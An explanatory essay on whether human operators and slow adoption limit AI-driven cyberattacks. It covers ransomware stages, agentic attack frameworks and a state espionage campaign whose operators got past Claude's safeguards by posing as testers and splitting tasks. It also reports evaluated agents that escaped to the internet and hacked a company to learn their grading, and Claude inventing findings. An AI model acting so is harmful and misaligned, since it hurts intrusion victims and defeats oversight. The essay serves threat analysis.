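# Human operators and slow adoption as limits on AI-driven cyberattacks

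## How a cyberattack works and what AI agents do in it

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on, alter or disable computer systems without their owner's consent. For most of the internet's history, people did the parts that required judgement and ordinary software did the repetitive parts. Since 2025 attackers have also given large parts of the work to AI models, and by late 2026 US agencies were responding to intrusions in which software ran much of the attack by itself. People disagree about how much harm will follow and how soon. Those who expect less harm, or later harm, argue that attacks still need people, that attackers take time to adopt new tools, and that many obstacles remain between a break-in and serious harm. Their argument depends on what tasks make up an attack and who does each one.

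An operator is a person who directs an attack or carries out its steps. Operators get into systems in two broad ways. They can obtain a real user's password by trickery, purchase or guesswork, or they can use a vulnerability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a program that attackers can exploit to compromise a system's security. An exploit is the code, or the sequence of actions, that turns the weakness into access. A patch is the software maker's fix for the weakness. It protects only the machines on which it has been installed, so a vulnerability can stay useful to attackers long after it is discovered. Unauthorised access by either route is an intrusion, even if it causes no damage.

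### The stages of a ransomware attack

Several organisations have published models of how attacks unfold, which divide an attack at different points but put events in much the same order. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage chain, which runs from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". IBM's *Understanding the adversary* divides most ransomware attacks into five stages. *Lifecycle of a Ransomware Incident*, from New Zealand's computer emergency team, CERT NZ, has three: initial access, consolidation and preparation, and impact on the target.

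Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the victim cannot read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. In a hypothetical example, a criminal group of four people attacks a food wholesaler with 400 employees, two refrigerated warehouses and an online ordering system for supermarkets.

The group first has to choose a target. Traditionally, people looked for a company that could pay, preferably in a country whose police could not reach them. Scripts, which are programs that follow a fixed list of instructions, already did the searching by checking huge numbers of internet addresses for a particular piece of outdated software. The search finds the wholesaler because nobody has patched its ordering system since the spring. One member of the group looks up the company's turnover and decides that it can pay.

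Finding a way in has historically required the most skill of any stage. Scripts could send thousands of fraudulent emails, try lists of stolen passwords and run ready-made exploits, but people had to tailor emails to convince particular employees and discover new vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a "zero-day", a vulnerability that has no patch yet, can take months of expert research. The time and expertise required limited the more complex attacks to well-funded groups. The wholesaler's attackers don't need a zero-day, because an exploit for the old ordering software has been in circulation for months.

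Many criminal groups skip this stage and buy access from a broker, who breaks into networks and sells the way in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites its finding that the median time for the first intruder to hand access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Brokers had begun to install the buyer's malicious software in advance. Ordinary automation nearly eliminated a human step, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting every faster attack to AI.

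The ordering system gives the four attackers a foothold, but the account they control has few privileges, and they want an administrator's rights. Scripts could list the accounts on a machine and test for common mistakes in its settings. When a test failed for an unfamiliar reason, the script stopped, and a person had to read the error, make a guess about this particular network and try something else.

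With an administrator's password, the group can move through the network from the ordering system to the file servers, the backups and the software that schedules the warehouses. Tools for mapping a network and reusing a password on many machines have long existed, but human operators had to work out which machines mattered to the business, stay connected to the computers they controlled, and judge how much activity the company's security staff would overlook.

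The group then harms the victim by copying contracts and payroll records, destroying the backups and encrypting what remains. Ransomware has always automated the encryption, but a person usually picked the documents most likely to embarrass the victim and the time of the attack, often a night or a weekend.

Collecting the money is the least technical stage and has depended most on people. Scripts could host a payment page and count down to a deadline, but the attackers still had to negotiate, prove they held the data and turn cryptocurrency into cash. This stage also depends on the wholesaler's managers, lawyers and insurer, who may take days to decide whether to pay.

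### From scripts to agents

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which pursues a goal over many steps and reacts to what it finds. It differs from a script at the points where the wholesaler's attackers would have had to step in. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI) lists the signs investigators use to recognise agents: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of passwords found along the way.

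A model can do none of this without software that passes it the output of tools, stores its findings and carries out its commands. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expects this software, called scaffolding, to become what separates dangerous attackers from ordinary ones. It cites a 2025 espionage campaign that used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an agent orchestrated those techniques.

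Scaffolding made for intrusions is called an agentic offensive framework. It lets AI agents plan and run the steps of an intrusion. Many such frameworks began as aids to penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses. The best-known is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, describes how it works. An operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents perform them with standard security tools, and the framework records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph. The operator has relatively little to do after entering the target and objective. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX has no model of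 its own and connects to models from outside suppliers. Analysts who examined attackers' copies found that they mostly used cheap Chinese models.

Agentic frameworks mainly let attackers work faster and attack more targets. The US cybersecurity agency CISA states in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that the frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. The wholesaler's unpatched ordering system was already open to a human group. But the FBI has seen ARTEX intrusions go from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) relays the FBI's warning that small groups can now run several intrusions at once, on a scale formerly beyond them. Four people who once spent a week attacking one wholesaler might now try dozens in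 a night.

It is unclear how much of the attack chain AI agents now carry out. The FBI describes automation from reconnaissance through data theft, but not of negotiation or payment. Cisco Talos reports "full automation of the attack chain", yet in the same account it expects the next development to be agents moving through networks unaided and then stealing data. It also considers it highly likely that a framework will in future run ransomware attacks from start to finish. By either account, agents have taken over the early stages most completely.

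### Four levels of AI involvement

The term "AI-enabled attack" covers very different cases, from a criminal asking a chatbot to correct an email to one typing a company's name into ARTEX and leaving it to run unattended. It helps to sort these cases by what people still have to do.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice to a person | Answers questions, explains errors, drafts text or code | Carry out every step on the target's systems |
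| 2. Automation of single steps | Performs one bounded task, such as sorting stolen documents | Choose the steps, join them together, deal with failures |
| 3. Agents under direction | Plan and run most steps, react to results | Set the target and goal, correct or approve at some points, make use of the result |
| 4. No human direction | Selects targets and pursues a goal through every stage | Nothing after release |

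Until recently, nearly all the evidence fell in the upper half of this table. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. In the examples they list, people asked about published vulnerabilities, had a model make fraudulent business emails more persuasive, or automated the removal of data from mail accounts they had already broken into. Attackers began moving to the third level in the past year or so. In September, according to *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group observed the more forward-leaning attackers moving from basic prompting to agentic workflows. CyberInsider, citing the group's findings, reports that one of them used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours.

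The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 belongs at the third level too. People selected about 30 targets and built the framework, and agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, by the company's estimate. A breach of Mexican government systems a few months later falls somewhere between the second level and the third, although news coverage described the two cases in similar terms. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, points out that the intruders steered their models through more than 1,000 prompts, and rates the operation as semi-automated at best.

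Careless wording does the most harm at the fourth level. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had conducted from end to end. That statement is now dated, given what Cisco Talos reported in November. But a framework that runs every technical step after an operator has named the victim is still at the third level, because a person chose whom to attack and why. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have long spread without an operator, but a traditional worm follows fixed instructions and cannot devise a new plan when the old one fails.

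*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a different scale, with six levels from no tools to full autonomy, and ranks systems by whether software does the planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating. The paper's main point is that automation differs from autonomy, so a tool may perform all of those tasks and still fall short of the top level. The scale suits security products, which must both find and repair weaknesses. Attackers don't need mitigation, and the most relevant variable for the present dispute is how much human work remains.

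### Espionage, crime and sabotage

The amount of human work also depends on what the attackers want. A spy in the wholesaler's network would copy the supply contracts and leave everything running, perhaps for months, because discovery ends the operation. Espionage needs patience, concealment and people who know which information is worth having. Maschmeyer argues that automation helps least with this work, because attackers depend on deception, which current models do poorly, and because a state that wants one particular ministry's files gains little from a method that works on a few targets in thirty. Maschmeyer made this argument in April 2026, before ARTEX existed, and it mainly concerns well-defended targets.

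Criminals seeking profit have more room for error. They don't need to breach a particular company, so they can fail at most of them if attempts cost little. Easily detected methods also do little harm to ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves with a ransom note anyway. Maschmeyer is sceptical about AI's benefits for states but expects it to give a major boost to criminals who attack poorly protected organisations. Unlike spies, criminals need a victim who agrees to pay or a buyer for the stolen data, and some way to keep the proceeds.

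Sabotage has different requirements. An attacker who wanted the wholesaler's stock to rot would have to understand how the refrigeration works, how staff would notice a fault and how quickly they could switch to manual control. Much of that knowledge is specific to one site. The attacker also needs a motive strong enough to act without payment, which is one reason governments and political groups are involved in such cases more often than gangs are.

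### Intrusion, damage and society-wide disruption

Reports of attacks often treat events of very different severity as the same, and can even confuse an attempt with an intrusion. In its November notice on ARTEX, the FBI described a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers that "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (customer accounts further down the chain). The version in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dated six days after the notice, describes "attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. There may have been thousands of intrusions if the first wording is correct, but possibly none beyond the original compromise if the second is.

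An intrusion becomes a damaging attack when it causes someone a loss. The same notice describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The theft may do some of those people lasting damage, but it does not in itself stop a bank from making payments. The intrusion at the wholesaler began when the group entered the ordering system, but the damage began later, when the group took the records and warehouse staff could no longer tell which pallet went to which lorry.

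Society-wide disruption occurs when a service that a large population relies on fails for long enough to change how people live. A high number of intrusions is not enough to show that this has happened. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) covers the agency's warning and reported incidents at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among dozens of other bodies. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the frameworks had affected, and a list of victims does not show which public services stopped or for how long. When an attack shuts down one food wholesaler, supermarkets order from its competitors and some shelves stay empty for a few days. A country's food supply would fail only if many wholesalers stopped at once, the remaining ones could not make up the difference, and repairs took longer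 than the shops' stocks lasted.

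## The argument that capable models will not quickly cause widespread damage

AI agents could become very good at breaking into networks long before they caused anything as serious as a failure of the food supply. The best-known general reasons to expect such a gap come from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades.

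In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the delays come after the research. They do not predict that AI research will stall, and they do not use "normal" to mean unimportant. They wrote mainly about the economy and accidents, and gave cyberattacks only a few paragraphs. The argument about attackers uses their reasoning, but it also depends on premises they never stated and on one they have since rejected.

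### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages through which a technology comes to affect society. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it can require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so society can change gradually even after a sudden advance in methods.

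For cyberattacks, a model that can plan an intrusion belongs to the first stage, and a framework such as ARTEX to the second. A ransomware gang adopts the framework when its members decide to use it. Diffusion would mean that most gangs had adopted it and changed how they recruit, divide their work and choose victims.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul A. David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who installed electric power found that it made them only slightly more efficient. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised work, how much freedom they gave workers, and whom they hired and trained. Firms in many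 industries had to find the right arrangement by experiment because they could not work it out from the dynamo's design.

### Why diffusion is slow

One reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow adoption is the harm that mistakes can do. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most of these relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to check before use. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a hospital would not know when it needed the prediction.

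Habits and organisations also change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their guide adds that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on any given day. They summarise this as "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can give millions of people access to a tool overnight, but they still have to learn how to use it. Both figures are old for this field. They are also averages, so a few people may still use the tools very heavily, which matters more for crime than for national productivity.

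Another reason is that AI systems learn more slowly when they cannot practise safely. The game-playing program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put cars that drove badly on public roads. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even in each company.

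Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers overestimate AI's practical value because they rely on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people taking the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it can practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to mark, the less it tends to resemble the contextual work that professionals do. Hacking fits this pattern less well than law does, because an agent gets immediate feedback on whether a password worked, while lawyers can disagree about the merits of a filing.

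Most of these obstacles exist because somebody faces consequences for an error or has to persuade an institution to change. A hospital answers to patients and regulators, and a carmaker can lose its licence. Criminals face other difficulties, and whether those slow them down is a separate question.

### Capability, power and downstream defences

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. In their analysis, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the system's behaviour match human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power. They recommend giving systems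 only the access they need, monitoring them, and building in circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They write in their guide that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

This argument is strongest when an organisation decides how much access to grant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, but an intruder doesn't ask for access. Passwords and permissions are part of what separates capability from power on a computer network, and a capable attacker tries to defeat them. The distinction between capability and power is still useful, because an agent that controls a wholesaler's ordering system doesn't control its lorries, though it offers less reassurance about the intrusion itself.

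On deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that the primary defences must lie "downstream" of the model, at the points where attackers try to use its output. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an employee a deceptive message to obtain a password or other access. The attacker might scan social media for personal details, choose a target, write a tailored message and then use the stolen credentials. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief, because the harmful purpose exists only in the attacker's plan. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse will not stop such attacks. They put more trust in email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training, which defenders developed over decades against human attackers and can strengthen against AI.

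The example suits a chatbot better than an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe each step as harmless in isolation, but logging in with a stolen password is hard to mistake for legitimate work such as marketing. An agent that plans a whole intrusion also has far more context than a model that writes one email. But their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the example. Victims would still need their own defences, because an attacker can divide the work among several agents or choose a model with weak safeguards.

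Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that they considered beyond its scope. Their discussion of arms races concerns accidents, so it does not cover cyberattacks against foreign countries. They do not estimate how quickly criminals adopt AI, how many operators an attack requires, or how much damage attackers could do. They do say that an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss", and they treat this as a reason to avoid concentrating so much control in one company.

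### What they have since written about cyberattacks

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities do not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment.

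Kapoor and Narayanan applied this separation to attackers the following May. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the labour market but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that only their labour-market argument rests on the speed of diffusion. Their view of misuse rests on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They add that an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They therefore do not accept the electrification of factories as a reason to expect AI-driven cyberattacks to arrive slowly.

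The argument's evidence on misuse comes from the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported vulnerabilities. Automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, because defenders funded them and knew their own systems better than outsiders did.

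Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the same to happen automatically with AI. They think attackers might regain the advantage, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They think restricting the most capable models would gain little time because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind.

Kapoor and Narayanan went further in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls cyberoffence an urgent risk because it has unusual properties that allow agents to carry it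 out autonomously. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity and paid too little attention to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be much better in some fields than in others. They are not certain that attackers will gain an overall advantage, but they judge that agents may soon make widespread cyberoffence possible and that this calls for urgent action.

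They kept the rest of their view. They say the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is some evidence that society gets warnings, but it comes from agents under evaluation at AI companies. A criminal group has good reason to keep its failures quiet and no duty to investigate them.

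### Why losses had not visibly risen

A month after *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Murray (2025) asked why AI-enabled cybercrime was not yet visible in figures for financial losses if AI was supposed to be so useful to criminals. The essay, published on the website 3 Quarks Daily, is titled *Fermi redux* after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked why nobody had seen any sign of extraterrestrial life if it was supposed to be common.

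Murray's explanation was economic. In general, a gang that earns a good living from stolen passwords and old exploits has little to gain from a tool that costs money, takes time to learn and may fail. This is a more direct reason to expect slow adoption by attackers than the history of electricity, but it depends on prices and alternatives, which can change quickly. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026), researchers say that restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics had kept cybercriminals from adopting AI, but that these barriers were starting to fall.

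Loss figures are an uncertain guide to criminals' use of AI, because they usually record how much victims lost, not whether the thief used AI. If a gang that used to need five people for an attack now needs two, but carries out the same number of attacks, its profits rise and its victims' losses stay the same. Losses would change only if the gang used the time it saved to attack more companies, or if newcomers entered the business. Loss figures that showed no sign of AI in May 2025 are therefore good evidence that AI had not yet caused a large surge in crime, but much weaker evidence that criminals were not using it. They also cannot reflect the frameworks that appeared the following year.

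### The argument in five premises

These strands can be combined into a single argument:

1. Attacks need people at decisive points, so the supply of capable operators limits how many attacks can take place.
2. Attackers adopt new tools slowly, even when the tools work.
3. Tests overstate how well AI models perform on real networks.
4. Serious damage takes more than an intrusion. It also depends on physical systems, on money, and on further acts by people.
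5. Defenders use the time gained to repair weaknesses and prepare for attacks.

No single author considered here holds all five premises. Maschmeyer comes closest to holding the first, but mainly about espionage. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that people would stay in control of advanced AI, but they were describing firms and institutions that want reliable results. Their later statement that agents can carry out cyberoffence autonomously counts against the premise.

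Murray's essay supports the second premise most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view of the whole economy, but since May 2026 they have explicitly declined to apply it to attackers.

They do hold the third premise for professional work in general, citing law and software engineering as examples. Extending it to intrusions is reasonable but needs evidence from real networks. Their admission that they underestimated progress in cybersecurity does not refute the premise, because a test can exaggerate an ability even while it is improving fast.

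The fourth premise resembles their more general claim, in the guide, that a long causal chain separates AI capabilities from effects on society. In the May 2026 essay, they describe such a chain for biological attacks, in which an attacker must obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and have practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. They give no such list for cyberattacks. The comparison is imperfect because software can complete some cyberattacks, such as encrypting a company's files, without any new material or equipment.

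Narayanan and Kapoor argue most clearly for the fifth premise, although they present it more as a recommendation than as a forecast. They write that the necessary work does not happen automatically and that the US government has a poor record of doing it.

### Delay, limited size and no takeover

People use these premises to support three conclusions, each of which requires more than the one before.

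| Conclusion | What it claims | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Widespread damage will come well after test results first suggest that it is possible | 1, 2 or 3. One is enough if the obstacle is large |
| Limited size | Damage will stay below society-wide disruption even after attackers have adopted the tools | 4, together with either 5 or a version of 1 that lasts |
| No takeover | Neither AI systems nor a few people using them will gain control over society within months | 4 and 5, in versions that hold against the most capable attackers and for routes other than cyberattacks |

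The easiest claim to defend is that damage will be delayed. If criminals take two years to learn a new tool, that alone delays the damage from it. Showing that damage will also be limited requires explaining what will limit it once they have learned to use the tool. The fourth premise limits the harm from a typical intrusion, but thousands of modest losses can still add up to a large one. Something must also limit the number of successful attacks, which could be either a lasting shortage of operators or better defences.

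Delay alone is not enough to prevent widespread damage. In a hypothetical country with 500 food wholesalers, each needs three weeks to recover from a ransomware attack. If attackers adopt AI agents immediately and hit five wholesalers a week, they carry out 520 attacks over two years. About 15 wholesalers, or 3 per cent, are out of action at any time, and the others can cover for them. If the gangs are slow to adopt the tools, there could instead be no attacks for two years, after which several gangs begin using them at the same time and hit 250 wholesalers in one week. That is fewer than half as many attacks, but half the country's wholesalers are shut at once.

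The outcome in the second case depends on how many wholesalers patched their systems during the two quiet years. If nine in ten of those 250 companies had done so, only 25 would have shut, or 5 per cent of the total. Slow adoption gave them time to patch but did not ensure that they would. It may even have made patching less likely, because a manager who has seen no attacks has little reason to spend money on preventing them. The step from delay to limited size therefore relies heavily on the fifth premise.

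Electrification supports the same conclusion, since factory owners waited decades for large gains but did eventually get them. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from claiming that effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call electricity transformative and warn that poorly defended institutions are at risk, so the objection is less damaging to them than to people who cite them to argue that harm will be small.

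The argument is harder to apply to a takeover, which might need only one sufficiently capable group or AI system. Slow adoption by the average criminal gang is weak evidence of how quickly the fastest actor could move. Delays in adoption could also postpone a rapid takeover without slowing it once it began. Low losses would not rule out a takeover already under way, because an intruder who quietly gained influence over important systems might do little visible damage until late.

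Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden takeover, including the one in *AI 2027*, mainly because they expect people and institutions to keep control over what AI systems are allowed to do. This claim is broader than any about the habits of cybercriminals, and their 2025 essay supports it only for civilian uses of AI. The essay's argument does not cover armed forces, which have large budgets and do not need to profit from an attack.

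## How much of an attack still needs a human operator

The first premise, that attacks need people at decisive points, covers two kinds of human work. Labour means carrying out the steps, such as scanning a network, reading error messages, trying passwords and sorting stolen files. Direction means choosing the goal and the target, approving risky moves and deciding when to stop. In the hypothetical attack on the food wholesaler, the four criminals spent nearly all their week on labour and perhaps two hours on direction.

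AI agents can do most of the work of an attack while people direct it. Attacks would then still need human operators, because people would make every important decision. But if each decision took two minutes, a shortage of operators would do little to limit the number of attacks. How much such a shortage limits attacks therefore depends on how much human time and skill an attack still takes, as well as on whether it needs a person at all.

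### The espionage campaign of 2025

The fullest public account of how attackers divide work between human operators and AI is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. At peak times these instances carried out several operations a second, faster than any person could type.

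People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords deeper in a network, and decided which data to take. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. In another, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on it.

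In these examples, humans account for about 3 to 5 per cent of the time, lower than Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent of total effort for the campaign. The difference may be due to work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets and starting each operation. Both figures describe effort within the automated campaign, so they do not show how much of a human team's original workload remained. That share could be quite different, because an hour of an agent's work might replace a day of a person's.

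Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Because of these errors, the operators had to check its results, though automation had removed much of their earlier work.

Anthropic could observe the attackers' agents unusually well because they ran on its own service, but it could not see the operators' planning, their use of other companies' models or most of what they did with the stolen information. It estimated the agents' share of the work at 80 to 90 per cent from the volume and pace of requests, and did not measure how long the people worked. It also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions, and the estimate probably leaves out those teams' hours.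 The human share of the whole espionage operation was therefore probably higher than 10 to 20 per cent. The research firm Forrester judged in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* that the attack "wasn't quite autonomous nor fully agentic".

The campaign was also unusual for its time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most attackers still used AI to prepare and apparently did the work inside the network themselves or with other tools. The sample contains only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

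By September 2026, Anthropic had seen criminals, political activists and lone individuals working the same way as the espionage group. In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One affiliate of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, collected sign-in credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware when they did, while the human operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are poor evidence of what a typical attacker does. None of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models,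 so they may also understate how much human work the best agents could take over.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published in spring 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. It describes human operators as central to directing AI and checking its output, and calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". Its main example is the Mexican breach, in which one person directed every stage. That is good evidence that people still direct attacks. But the same person broke into nine government agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of operators keeps attacks rare.

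### What Google and the FBI found in 2026

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on attackers' use of AI, draws on Mandiant's investigations of intrusions, misuse of Google's own Gemini models, and its analysts' research. In September, Google had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026), but it had seen agents coordinate parts of attacks under human direction. In one case, CyberInsider reports, the agents used written playbooks to manage their scans and fixed errors as they arose.

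Two months later Google announced it had found attackers using a framework it calls exploit_agent. The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, infers which weakness the update repaired, writes an exploit and runs it. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee calls it the first example her group had identified of an attacker automating all three tasks of finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access.

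Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack run "end-to-end" without a person at any stage. However, the Google statement that Otto quotes covers only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Google also found scripts for exploring compromised systems and guessing passwords, but finding them on a server does not establish who or what started them. Somebody had installed the framework and connected it to AI models, and the victims' data suggested a preference for French media, entertainment and education websites. A person seems to have given the direction once, in advance, and left the agents to carry it out.

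Google's own scale of autonomy supports this narrower reading. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* that Google's analysts put the threat at Stage 5, where AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This corresponds to the third of the four levels described earlier, agents under direction. Google also had a commercial reason to choose a dramatic headline, since it announced the findings alongside its own AI security products in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

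Google's observations changed between September and November, but attackers may have begun earlier. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the framework was found on a server its operator had left exposed. More careful attackers could have run something similar for months without Google knowing. The evidence could also understate human involvement, because an exposed server shows how somebody configured a framework but only partly records how often a person stepped in.

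Removing human operators can also make an attack easier to detect. Google found that agents acting without restrictions leave obvious traces. Detection is a bigger problem for spies than for criminals.

People still directed the tools in the campaigns that the FBI warned about on 5 December 2026, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In the campaigns documented so far, people also chose the targets and oversaw the runs. The FBI didn't say how many incidents there were, and CISA referred to "numerous" incidents without separating attempts from intrusions. Government investigators see much of an attack from the victim's side. They can tell from a victim's logs that commands arrived too quickly for a person to have typed them, but not how long a person spent deciding what the agents should do.

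### How much automation can speed up an attack

The remaining human work sets a limit on how much faster a single attack can become. Suppose that people originally did all of the work, that they must still supply a share *h* of that working time, and that agents do the rest *s* times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

As the agents get faster, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit, 1/*h*. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of its work is split across many processors.

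| Human share of the original work | Speed-up if agents are 10 times faster than people | Speed-up if agents are 100 times faster | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If an attack would take a human team 100 hours, at least 20 hours of work would remain if humans still had to do 20 per cent of it, and at least one hour if they had to do 1 per cent. With a human share of 20 per cent, increasing the agents' speed from 10 to 100 times that of humans raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Once agents are fast, attackers save more time by removing a human approval step than by switching to a faster model.

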